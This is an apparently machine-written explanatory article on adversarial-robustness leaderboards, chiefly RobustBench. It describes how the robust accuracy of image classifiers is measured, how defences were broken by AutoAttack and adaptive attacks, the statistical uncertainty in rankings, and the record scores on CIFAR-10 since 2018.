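# Adversarial-robustness leaderboards as a measure of progress

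## What a robustness leaderboard records

An adversarial-robustness leaderboard is a public table that ranks image classifiers by how often they stay correct when an attacker is allowed to alter the image slightly. The main one is RobustBench, which researchers at the University of Tübingen, EPFL in Lausanne and Princeton University launched in 2020. Its tables also list each model's accuracy on unaltered images, its architecture, its use of extra training data and where its paper appeared, so they can also be used to study the research field. The top score has risen over the years, but whether that shows progress in the field depends first on what the scores measure.

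### Adversarial examples

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Modern classifiers are neural networks, and ordinary training makes them very accurate on pictures that resemble their training images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took correctly classified images and searched for the smallest change that would make the network return a chosen wrong label. They found such a change for every image they tried, on every network they studied, and a person could hardly tell the altered picture from the original. They named these altered pictures adversarial examples. The definition has barely changed since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a panda picture that a network labels correctly until someone applies a small,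 well-crafted change.

Random noise is much less effective than adversarial changes at fooling a network. Szegedy and colleagues added noise to MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, until the digits were hardly readable, and the network still labeled about half of them correctly. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large made it mislabel every image. Many of the altered images also fooled networks that had a different design or had learned from different images, so the weakness was not specific to one training run.

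Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simple explanation. Take a classifier that multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every input by a tiny amount ε, always in the direction that raises the sum, the sum grows by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. No single input changes by more than ε, but the total grows with the number of inputs, and even a small picture has thousands. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen, and they built a one-step attack on the idea. The attacker computes the gradient of the network's loss, that is, how fast a measure of its error would change as each pixel value rises. The attacker then moves every value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

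$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

Here x is the image, y is its correct label, θ is the network's weights and L is the loss. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, this single step raised one network's error rate to 87%.

### Threat models and the two accuracies

Any classifier fails if the attacker may swap the image for another one, so a claim of robustness needs a threat model, a rule for what the attacker may do. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the leaderboard, defines the threat model as the set of changes that the attacker may add to an image. The paper assumes a "white-box" attacker, who knows the model completely. In most research, the set contains every change up to a maximum size ε, which researchers choose so that none of these changes should alter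 the correct label. The size of a change depends on the norm used to measure it, and two norms are most common.

The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change it makes to any single value. Digital images commonly store each pixel's red, green and blue values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1, so one step equals 1/255. A limit of ε = 8/255 lets the attacker change each value by up to eight steps, about 3% of the full range, so a value of 128 could become anything from 120 to 136. The attacker can change all 3,072 values in a 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR-10 image at once, raising some and lowering others.

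The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Under the usual limit of ε = 0.5, an attacker could change a single colour value by half its range, or change every value in a CIFAR-10 image by only about 2.3 steps out of 255. The limits for the two norms allow different attacks, so a score under one is not comparable with a score under the other.

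Once the threat model is fixed, a classifier has two accuracies. Clean accuracy, which RobustBench calls standard accuracy, is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under every change the threat model permits. The threat model also permits leaving the image unaltered, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

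Measuring clean accuracy takes one pass over the test images. Robust accuracy is much harder to measure, because nobody can try every permitted change. Croce and colleagues note that the exact computation is intractable in general, and that for the usual norms it is NP-hard (no known method solves it efficiently) even for a single-layer network. Evaluators instead run attacks and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. A successful attack proves that the model fails on an image, but a better attack might succeed where others did not, so the count is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

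### Adversarial training

Croce and colleagues observed that the best models on the early RobustBench tables all used variants of adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked versions of its training images. Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early form of it on MNIST, mixing clean images with images from their one-step attack, and the error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

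Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method the form that later work built on. They wrote the goal as a single optimisation problem, which for a training set of N images takes this form:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

In the formula, each image xᵢ, with its correct label yᵢ, gets its own change δᵢ, whose size in the chosen norm may not exceed ε. The attacker solves the inner maximisation by finding the change that makes the loss on that image as large as possible. The sum divided by N is the average of these worst-case losses over the training images. The trainer solves the outer minimisation by finding weights θ that make this average as small as possible. If the loss were small for all permitted changes, no permitted attack could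 succeed.

In practice the two tasks alternate. For each batch of training images, an attack searches for damaging changes, and an ordinary training step then adjusts the weights using the attacked images in place of the originals. Mądry and colleagues used an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random point within the permitted set and takes several small steps of the kind Goodfellow and colleagues had used, moving the image back into the set whenever a step takes it outside. The repeated steps matter because when they trained networks against the one-step attack at large ε, the networks fitted that attack's narrow range of examples and showed no robustness against PGD.

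"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports that an adversarially trained network reached 87.3% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training. Under attacks limited to ε = 8/255, the same network's accuracy fell as the attack got stronger, from 56.1% against the one-step method to 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

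### Broken defences and the first public tests

Adversarial training was one of many proposed defences. Croce and colleagues cite a count of more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, and add that it was often unclear which defences worked. The confusion arose because teams often tested a new defence only with known attacks and reported high robust accuracy. Other researchers would then design an attack for that particular defence, known as an adaptive attack, and the accuracy would fall sharply.

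Carlini, who has taken part in much of this re-testing, explains in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* why passing a known test is weak evidence of robustness. There are often thousands of ways to make a fixed attack fail, however powerful it is, by subtly breaking it without necessarily making the model safer. Good advice on evaluation did not solve the problem quickly. The later *Are Adversarial Example Defenses Improving* describes how Carlini and three colleagues picked thirteen defences from the preceding two years to see whether matters had improved. He had expected the answer to be "undeniably". They got around all thirteen, although these defences had appeared at leading machine-learning conferences and their authors had attempted adaptive attacks.

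A robust accuracy that a defence's own authors report is thus weak evidence, and comparing such figures across papers is worse. Several groups tried to supply an outside test:

- Mądry and colleagues published their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks as open challenges and invited anyone to attack them. This tested those networks hard, but it ranked no others.
- Competitions at the NeurIPS conference in 2017 and 2018 sought the most robust models for specific attacks. They closed on a fixed date, so they captured the best defences of that moment only.
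- The website robust-ml.org collected authors' claims together with other people's attempts to refute them. It ran no baseline attack of its own, and outsiders sent in evaluations too rarely to keep it current.
- The AutoAttack table, which Francesco Croce maintained, applied one fixed set of four attacks to many published models.

RobustBench grew out of the last of these, the AutoAttack table. Its founders wrote on its first home page that it was continuously updated and added adaptive evaluations, downloadable models and explicit entry rules. Only RobustBench is still actively maintained.

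### RobustBench: tracks, rules and columns

The leaderboard began with CIFAR-10 alone. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021), in the workshop version of *RobustBench*, counted 46 models under the ℓ∞ threat model, nine under ℓ2 and seven for common corruptions. They later added CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in a thousand classes. Each combination of a dataset and a threat model forms a track with its own ranking. In the documentation of the software package, as of May 2026, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues list downloadable models for seven tracks:

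| Dataset | Threat model | Downloadable models |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 76 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | 21 |
| CIFAR-10 | common corruptions | 17 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 38 |
| CIFAR-100 | common corruptions | 12 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, ε = 4/255 | 30 |
| ImageNet | common corruptions | 12 |

Some of these counts include a model trained in the ordinary way as a point of reference. The online tables are longer because not every team lets RobustBench distribute its model. The corruption tracks measure average accuracy on images with fog, blur and similar damage, whereas in the other tracks an attacker picks the worst case.

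Croce and colleagues admit only models that meet three conditions, all meant to keep out models that make standard attacks fail without becoming more robust.

1. The model must in general have non-zero gradients with respect to its input. The strongest standard attacks follow the gradient. A model that first rounds its input coarsely can have a gradient of zero, which leaves those attacks without a direction. Attacks that do without gradients perform less well, and the known workarounds need tailoring to each model.
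2. The computation from image to label must be fully deterministic. A model with a random component may label the same image differently on two runs, so that even the definition of robust accuracy changes. Randomness also makes the attacker's gradient estimates noisy. Averaging over many runs often helps, but not always enough.
3. The model must not run an optimisation loop while it classifies. Some defences carry out a small search for every image before they return a label. To attack such a model by gradient, one has to trace the gradient back through the whole search, which is very difficult or extremely expensive, and evaluators usually fall back on hand-made attacks.

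These rules make the leaderboard more reliable but narrower, and Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may bias it. They promised to relax them if dependable standard tests appear for the excluded types. A new entry also needs a publicly available paper, and its authors must share the trained model with the organisers, who run AutoAttack on it. Entries without a shared model can appear temporarily, marked "unverified". Anyone may submit a stronger attack on a listed model.

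The CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ table is the longest and the most studied. In April 2026 the RobustBench website listed 98 entries there, plus a vanilla model in last place. The table has nine columns, shown here with the values of one entry:

| Column | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | Position by best known robust accuracy | 11 |
| Method | Title of the paper, with notes on the model or its evaluation | *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* |
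| Standard accuracy | Clean accuracy | 92.23% |
| AutoAttack robust accuracy | Accuracy after the four standard attacks | 66.58% |
| Best known robust accuracy | Lowest figure from any accepted evaluation | 66.56% |
| AA eval. potentially unreliable | Warning that AutoAttack may have overrated the model; "Unknown" for many older entries | No |
| Extra data | Whether training used real images beyond the standard set | Yes |
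| Architecture | Design and size of the network | WideResNet-70-16 |
| Venue | Conference, journal or preprint server, with date | arXiv, Mar 2021 |

The row describes a residual convolutional network, a common design for image recognition, with 70 layers and 16 times the standard width. It was trained with extra real photographs, and its paper is a preprint. The network correctly classifies 9,223 of the 10,000 unaltered test images. It still classifies 6,658 correctly under AutoAttack, and 6,656 in the paper's own evaluation, which added a further attack. The clean–robust gap, a model's clean accuracy minus its robust accuracy, is 25.67 percentage points. The vanilla model at the bottom of the table has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The entry's clean accuracy is 2.55 points lower than the vanilla model's, although the vanilla model is also a smaller network. The row was first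 in the table that Croce and colleagues printed in their paper. Its figures have not changed since, but ten entries now rank above it.

RobustBench ranks models by their best known figure, so the model with the highest AutoAttack accuracy may not rank first. In April 2026, the second-ranked model had an AutoAttack accuracy of 75.28%, compared with 73.71% for the leader, but an additional attack had lowered the second-ranked model's best known figure to 73.10%. RobustBench also keeps a data file for each model that includes the robust accuracy its authors first reported, which the online table omits. For one model from 2020, the reported accuracy was 58%, while the AutoAttack accuracy was 53.42%.

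### From a rising score to progress

The founders' stated goal was to "systematically track the real progress in adversarial robustness". The obvious way to use the table for this is to follow its top score over time. Inferring progress in the field from a rise in that score requires five premises, and if any one of them is false, the score could rise without that progress.

1. The scores are close to the truth. Every robust accuracy in the table is an upper bound, so a higher figure may belong to a more robust model or to one that the available attacks handle less well.
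2. The gains come from better methods. A team can also raise the score by applying a known method to a larger network, with more images or more computing power.
3. The listed models represent the field. A table can only speak for defences that meet the entry rules and whose authors, or the organisers, took the trouble to add them.
4. The gains did not come at the expense of clean accuracy. A classifier that withstands more attacks but mislabels more ordinary photographs has exchanged one kind of error for another.
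5. The threat model stands for the robustness that matters. Croce and colleagues themselves caution that a good result on their benchmark does not guarantee safety in real-world use, where an attacker need not respect a limit of eight steps per colour value.

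## How robust accuracy is measured and how far it can be wrong

The leaderboard can only show progress if its scores are close to the models' true robust accuracy. A score is too high if the attack misses changes to the input that would have fooled the model. Such misses inflated one listed model's AutoAttack score by 11 percentage points. The test set is also a finite sample, so chance can move a score in either direction, usually by less than one point.

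### Why an attack can only overstate robustness

The definition of robust accuracy covers every change that the threat model permits. Write S(x) for the set of all permitted versions of an image x. On n test images xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ, a model f has the true robust accuracy

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{x' \in S(x_i)} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x') = y_i\right]$$

The bracket is 1 when the model returns the correct label and 0 otherwise, so the minimum is 1 only if the model labels every version in S(xᵢ) correctly. An attack tests only some of those versions. The minimum over some versions cannot be lower than the minimum over all of them, so the measured figure is an upper bound on R.

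Certification methods give a lower bound on R, which is the share of images for which they can prove that no permitted change alters the label. RobustBench lists both bounds for one CIFAR-10 entry, a five-layer network with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 32.64%. R for that model is therefore known to within 40 images, although its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. Croce and colleagues decided against measuring lower bounds because these often fall far below R, especially for models that were not trained for certification. As a result, the gap between the listed score and R is unknown for almost every entry.

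### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Projected gradient descent (PGD), the repeated-step attack that Mądry and colleagues used, needs a step size, and a bad choice can make a weak model look robust. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tried to avoid this problem by combining two new versions of PGD with two existing attacks and fixing all the settings in advance. On the leaderboard, the four attacks run in sequence, each one only on the images where the earlier attacks failed, and a model gets credit for an image only if all four fail.

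**APGD-CE** is PGD with an automatic step size. It tries to raise the cross-entropy (CE) loss, the usual measure of a classifier's error, which grows as the model's probability for the correct class falls. The attack begins with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted range. It checks its progress after 22, 41 and 57 of its 100 steps, and at shorter intervals from then on. It halves the step size and resumes from the best image found so far if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. This lets the attack search widely at first and then refine what it finds. Croce and Hein compared this scheme with six versions of ordinary PGD on 43 models. With the cross-entropy loss, it beat the best of the six on 32 models.

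**Targeted APGD-DLR** keeps the step-size scheme and replaces the loss, because cross-entropy can leave an attack without a direction. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Suppose that it gives four classes the logits 10, 6, 2 and 2, and that the class with 10 is correct. The correct class then has a probability of about 98%. If someone multiplies every logit by 100, the model still makes exactly the same decisions, but the probability rounds to 1 in computer arithmetic and the gradient rounds to zero. Croce and Hein's alternative, the difference of logits ratio, does not react to such scaling:

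$$\text{DLR}_t = -\,\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4}\right)}$$

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class and z_t is the logit of the wrong class the attack targets. π₁, π₃ and π₄ are the classes with the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest logits. In the example, with the second class as the target, the loss is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5, and it stays at −0.5 after the multiplication by 100. The loss is positive exactly when the target's logit is higher than the correct class's. The attack targets the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn, which on CIFAR-10 are all the wrong classes.

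**Targeted FAB** (fast adaptive boundary) looks for the smallest change that moves the image into a given wrong class, whereas APGD looks for any successful change within the limit ε. At each step, FAB treats the boundary between the two classes as if it were flat. The attack succeeds if the smallest change it finds is within ε. FAB follows the gradients of the logits rather than the gradient of the loss, so it can work on some models where the latter is useless.

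**Square Attack** uses no gradients. It makes random changes to the image, uses only the scores the model returns, and keeps a change if it brings the model closer to a mistake. AutoAttack allows it 5,000 queries per image. Square is usually the weakest of AutoAttack's four attacks on CIFAR-10, but it still works when a defence has made the gradients meaningless.

### How far published claims fell

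Croce and Hein's results for four CIFAR-10 defences illustrate why one attack is not enough to measure robust accuracy. Each attack's column gives each model's accuracy under that attack alone.

| Defence | Clean | APGD-CE | Targeted APGD-DLR | Targeted FAB | Square | AutoAttack | Published claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
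| Neural level sets | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| Jacobian regularization | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

The level-sets model has the scaling problem described above. Almost every entry of its cross-entropy gradient was zero, and APGD-CE barely lowered its accuracy. On the k-winners-take-all model, targeted FAB broke no images, while Square, which uses the least information about the model, broke the most. The four attacks also break partly different images. Targeted APGD-DLR alone left Mądry and colleagues' model with 44.28% accuracy, and the other three attacks together broke another 24 of the 10,000 images.

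Targeted APGD-DLR was the most dependable component. It was never more than 12 points worse than the best single attack on any model. The largest gaps for the other attacks were 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square and 89 for APGD-CE.

Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models from recent papers. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. The exception was a model whose published figure came from PGD with 180 restarts, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack, and the two results were within 0.03 points of each other. Some of the published figures came from only part of the test set, which may explain a few of the smaller differences but not the large ones.

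Of the 25 models tested on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, sixteen lost less than 6 points of robust accuracy and the other nine lost between 11 and 40. Most of the sixteen used variants of adversarial training, so their robustness was real but somewhat overstated. Several of the nine had almost no robustness. A published figure from this period could be slightly or completely wrong, and readers could not tell which from the figure alone.

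### Three entries that further attacks corrected

AutoAttack can also overstate robustness. Its gradient-based attacks have more information than Square and should normally do at least as well, so if Square breaks many images that they missed, the gradients are probably misleading. Croce and colleagues therefore made AutoAttack print a warning whenever Square lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points (20 images on CIFAR-10) below the level the gradient-based attacks reached. RobustBench marks such entries as potentially unreliable and invites further attacks on them. It records any lower result in the best-known column, which determines the rank.

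| Entry | AutoAttack | Best known | Marked unreliable | What lowered the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% | Yes | Square with 30 restarts instead of one |
| Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | Yes | Altered images made on a related network |
| MeanSparse RaWideResNet-70-16 | 72.08% | 68.94% | No | APGD with a substitute gradient |

The k-winners-take-all model prompted the rule. In each layer, the network keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which values are kept, so the output jumps, and a gradient calculated at one point is useless a short distance away. Running Square 30 times from different random starts broke a further 1,110 images. Even 7.40% may be too high. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked a smaller network that used the same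 defence. They averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around each image, which reduced the network's robust accuracy from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%. RobustBench mentions that result beside the entry but does not use it for the ranking, because it is for a different model.

The Neural ODE entry takes an existing network, the WideResNet-70-16 that now ranks eleventh with 66.56% robust accuracy, and adds a component that solves a differential equation. Under AutoAttack, the addition appeared to raise robust accuracy by almost 5 points. Evaluators then ran APGD on the original network, whose gradients are useful for attacks, and tested the modified network on the altered images. Together with AutoAttack's own successes, these images lowered the modified network's robust accuracy to 64.20%, 2.36 points below the original's. The component had made the model harder to attack using gradients,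 but there is no remaining evidence that it made the model more robust. The entry has higher clean accuracy than the original network, 93.73% against 92.23%.

The warning did not catch MeanSparse, a method that Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, apply to a network after its training has finished. For every channel of internal values, they calculate the average μ and the standard deviation σ over the training images. They then insert an operator before each activation function:

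$$a_{\text{out}} = \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |a_{\text{in}} - \mu| \le \alpha\sigma \\ a_{\text{in}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Amini and colleagues' operator replaces values close to the average with the average itself and leaves all others unchanged. They argue that small variations around the average carry little information about the label, but that an attacker can exploit them. Applying the operator to the leading CIFAR-10 model raised AutoAttack accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%, which they reported as a new record.

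The operator's output is constant near the average, so its gradient there is zero. Amini and colleagues give this as their reason for adding the operator after training instead of before. The zero gradient also hinders an attacker who follows gradients. Amini and colleagues then searched for the α that gave the highest measured robustness, and such a search may favour whichever value hinders the attack most.

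A known remedy is to run the model normally but replace the non-smooth operator with a smooth function when calculating the gradient. APGD with this substitution lowered the RaWideResNet-70-16 entry's robust accuracy to 68.94%, below the 71.07% of the same network without MeanSparse. It lowered the supposed record-holder to 73.10%, again below the unmodified network, so the modified model ranks second despite its higher AutoAttack score. Square did not noticeably outperform the ordinary gradient attacks on either model, so neither entry carries a warning.

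If RobustBench ranked models by AutoAttack accuracy, MeanSparse would lead the CIFAR-10 table and the record would be 1.57 points higher. Three of the top five places would go to entries whose measured accuracy other attacks have since lowered by 2.2 to 7.1 points. Those three now rank second, seventh and sixteenth. Overstated scores tend to gather near the top because they raise a model's rank.

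Across the whole table, corrections are rarer and mostly tiny. The AutoAttack figure and the best-known figure differ for 16 of the 98 entries. For eleven of these, the authors had added one further attack to their own evaluation, which lowered the score by at most 0.13 points. The other five are k-winners-take-all, the Neural ODE model, the two MeanSparse models and one ensemble that lost 0.37 points. The two figures are equal for the remaining 82 entries, which may mean that AutoAttack is accurate for them, or only that nobody has reported a stronger attack.

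### Standardized and adaptive evaluation

A fixed set of attacks is the same for every model, so it can't be adapted to a particular defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues make the strongest case for adaptive evaluation in their study of thirteen defences. They report that almost no one proposing a defence in 2017 tried an adaptive attack on it, while a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020, but these attacks were often too weak to expose the flaws. No single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

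One of Tramèr and colleagues' cases shows why more computing power would not have helped. The defence tries to detect altered images instead of labelling them correctly. It adds random noise to an image and rejects the image if the logits move by an unusual amount. PGD makes the model abnormally confident in the wrong label, which triggers the detector, and extra steps would have pursued the same objective. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for changes that gave an image the same logits as an ordinary picture from a different class. The detector's claimed detection rate was 71.4%, but it caught only 17% of these attacks, or 10% in a more elaborate version. When they also accounted for the noise in their search, it caught none.

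Croce and colleagues accept much of this argument. They preferred to test some defences reliably rather than admit every design and risk drastically overrating some, so their entry rules exclude designs that no standard attack tests well. They consider AutoAttack accurate for most of the remaining models and rely on outside evaluations for the rest.

Standardizing also has a practical advantage, because an adaptive attack takes expert time and its result depends on the attacker's skill and persistence. A model may lose several points after an expert attacks it, while a rival keeps its full score because no expert has tried. The best-known column therefore reflects how much scrutiny a model has received as well as how robust it is. The problem is smaller in the AutoAttack column, where every model faces the same attacks, but developers can run those attacks in advance and keep whatever changes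 raise the score.

The disagreement is about how large AutoAttack's errors are on the models that RobustBench admits. For models trained with ordinary adversarial training, the evidence favours Croce and colleagues, since the additional attacks in the table changed these models' scores by hundredths of a point. MeanSparse is evidence against them, because it met the entry rules, triggered no warning and would have held the record if scored with AutoAttack alone.

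A later case shows how badly AutoAttack can perform outside those rules. The 2024 defence in "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" gives a network several noisy copies of the image at different resolutions. It combines predictions from several layers using a rule called CrossMax, which discards the most extreme scores. The paper claimed 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. It also noted that attacks without a size limit produced pictures resembling the target class, as earlier researchers had seen with robust models.

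Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its public code and measured 61.8% under AutoAttack. They then strengthened the attack in stages:

- PGD with 500 steps lowered the accuracy to 54.0%.
- Attacking a copy of the model that used a simple average in place of CrossMax, and transferring the altered images, lowered it to 32.6%.
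- Averaging each gradient over many random runs lowered it to 27.5%.
- More steps, more averaging and a different loss lowered it to 11.3%.

Taking the better of two teams' attacks for each image left an accuracy of 10.9%, a drop of 51 points. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 47.9% to 13.6%. Zhang and colleagues used only 100 test images, but the sampling error of about 3 points is small compared with the first drop. They needed no new techniques, and concluded that a standard tool such as AutoAttack is not sufficient on its own. Both of AutoAttack's designers are co-authors. However, the defence is randomized, so RobustBench would not have admitted it.

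Adaptive evaluations can be wrong too. An earlier version of the same study contained a programming error that allowed changes ten times larger than the limit, which made the defence look weaker than it was. One of the defence's designers found the mistake. In the corrected study, one program saves the altered images and a separate one checks them against the original model and data.

### Differences between attack programs

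*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested how reliable the attack programs themselves are by comparing 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on nine models. Each implementation was limited to 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting both predictions and gradient calculations. For each image, the study recorded the smallest successful change that any implementation found. It then scored each implementation by how closely it matched these best results over the whole range of ε, with 100% for a perfect match.

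None of the 102 attacks reached 100%, which supports the practice of combining several attacks. AutoAttack's main components, targeted APGD and ordinary APGD, scored highest for the ℓ∞ norm on CIFAR-10, at 97.6% and 97.5%. But these scores only compare attacks with one another, so they would not reflect a small adversarial change that every attack missed.

APGD's score depended heavily on the implementation. Under the leaderboard's main norm, it scored 97.5% in its original code and 77.5% in a widely available library called ART, a loss of 20 points. Under the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, it fell from 90.9% to about 26%, a loss of about 65 points. The ART version restarts five times by default and the original only once, so the ART version used up its budget before it could look for smaller changes. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) repeats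 the ℓ1 figures as a warning to practitioners without mentioning the norm.

On ImageNet, the original code scored 39.1% for the ℓ∞ norm, compared with 97% for the version in another library, AdvLib. The original used cross-entropy loss by default, while AdvLib used the difference of logits ratio, which Croce and Hein introduced because cross-entropy sometimes fails.

These differences matter for the figures that authors report about their own defences, because two teams may both say they tested with APGD when one test was much stronger than the other. They do not affect the ranking of models in the AutoAttack column, because the organisers run the same code on every model they receive.

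### Sampling error and small differences in rank

Even a perfect attack would leave some uncertainty, since the test images are a sample of all the pictures of that kind. If a model has a robust accuracy p on n randomly chosen images, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance deviation, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a robust accuracy of 71.07% measured on 10,000 test examples, the standard error is about 0.45 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly 0.9 points in each direction.

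The models in fourth and fifth place on the CIFAR-10 table have robust accuracies of 71.07% and 70.69%, a difference of 38 images out of 10,000. If evaluators had tested them on two separate samples, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.64 points, which is larger than the 0.38-point difference. The order of the two models could easily be due to chance.

In fact, both models faced the same images, and this allows a sharper comparison. Images that both models get right, or both get wrong, tell nothing about which is better. Only the images on which they disagree matter. Let b be the number that only the fourth-placed model classifies correctly under attack, and c the number that only the fifth-placed model does. The totals fix b − c at 38, and the standard error of that difference is approximately √(b + c) images. The more the two models fail on the same difficult pictures,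 the smaller b + c becomes. The table gives only totals, so the disagreement counts below are assumptions:

| Images on which the models disagree | b | c | Standard error | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,128 (if their failures were unrelated) | 2,083 | 2,045 | 0.64 points | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 519 | 481 | 0.32 points | 1.2 |
| 300 | 169 | 131 | 0.17 points | 2.2 |

The fourth-placed model is significantly better at the usual 5% level only if the two models disagree on fewer than about 375 images. Anyone who has both models can count these disagreements, which cannot be worked out from the ranking.

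Other sources of variation are smaller or harder to measure. AutoAttack starts from random points, so its result varies slightly between runs. Croce and colleagues repeated it four times on a CIFAR-10 model and found a standard deviation of 0.016 points, fewer than two images. Training is also random, so a second run of the same method could produce a model with a different score. Each row describes one finished model, so it supports claims about that model better than claims about the method. The calculation also assumes that the test images are new to the model, which is harder to guarantee when training uses millions of synthetic images that may resemble them.

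These doubts matter little for larger differences. First and tenth place are 6.4 points apart, or 640 images, about ten times the standard error for separate samples. Neighbouring places in the top ten differ by 33 to 151 images, so an exact rank means much less than a position near the top or the middle. However, sampling error does not account for missed attacks. The 95% interval around MeanSparse's 72.08% ran from about 71.2% to 73.0%, and the best-known figure now lies more than 2 points below it.

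The ImageNet track uses fewer images. Croce and colleagues drew 5,000 at random from the validation set, because attacking all 50,000 would take too much computation, and they use the same 5,000 for every model. At 71%, the standard error rises from 0.45 to 0.64 points, and a gap of 0.38 points shrinks to 19 images. Actual ImageNet scores are lower, and the standard error grows slightly as scores approach 50%. It is 0.69 points for the 59.56% that Amini and colleagues gave as the record before their own entry. Without a paired comparison, two models at that level would have to be about 1.9 points apart before chance became an unlikely explanation. The software adds a little more uncertainty. Croce and colleagues found that different versions of the same image-processing libraries could change a model's clean accuracy by up to 0.16 points, or eight images.

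## The record score since 2018 and what raised it

On the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ track, the best known robust accuracy rose from 44.04% for a model published in 2018 to 73.71% for one published in 2024. The series starts with Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. The record then passed to TRADES, which uses a different loss, and to papers by Hendrycks, Carmon, Gowal, Rebuffi, Wang and Peng, each with colleagues. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) set the current record. The table's scores and dates are from RobustBench as of April 2026.

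| Date | Record holder | Network | Additional images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mądry and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% | |
| 2019 | TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 84.92% | 53.08% | 9.04 |
| 2019 | Hendrycks and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | Real | 87.11% | 54.92% | 1.84 |
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | Real | 89.69% | 59.53% | 4.61 |
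| Oct 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | Real | 91.10% | 65.87% | 6.34 |
| Mar 2021 | Rebuffi and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | Real | 92.23% | 66.56% | 0.69 |
| 2023 | Wang and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% | 4.13 |
| 2023 | Peng and colleagues | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.27% | 71.07% | 0.38 |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% | 2.64 |

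Two other 2020 entries, with 60.04% and 60.65%, also beat the 2019 record, but the listed dates do not show that either came before Gowal and colleagues' paper. About three-quarters of the total rise, 21.8 of 29.7 points, had happened by October 2020.

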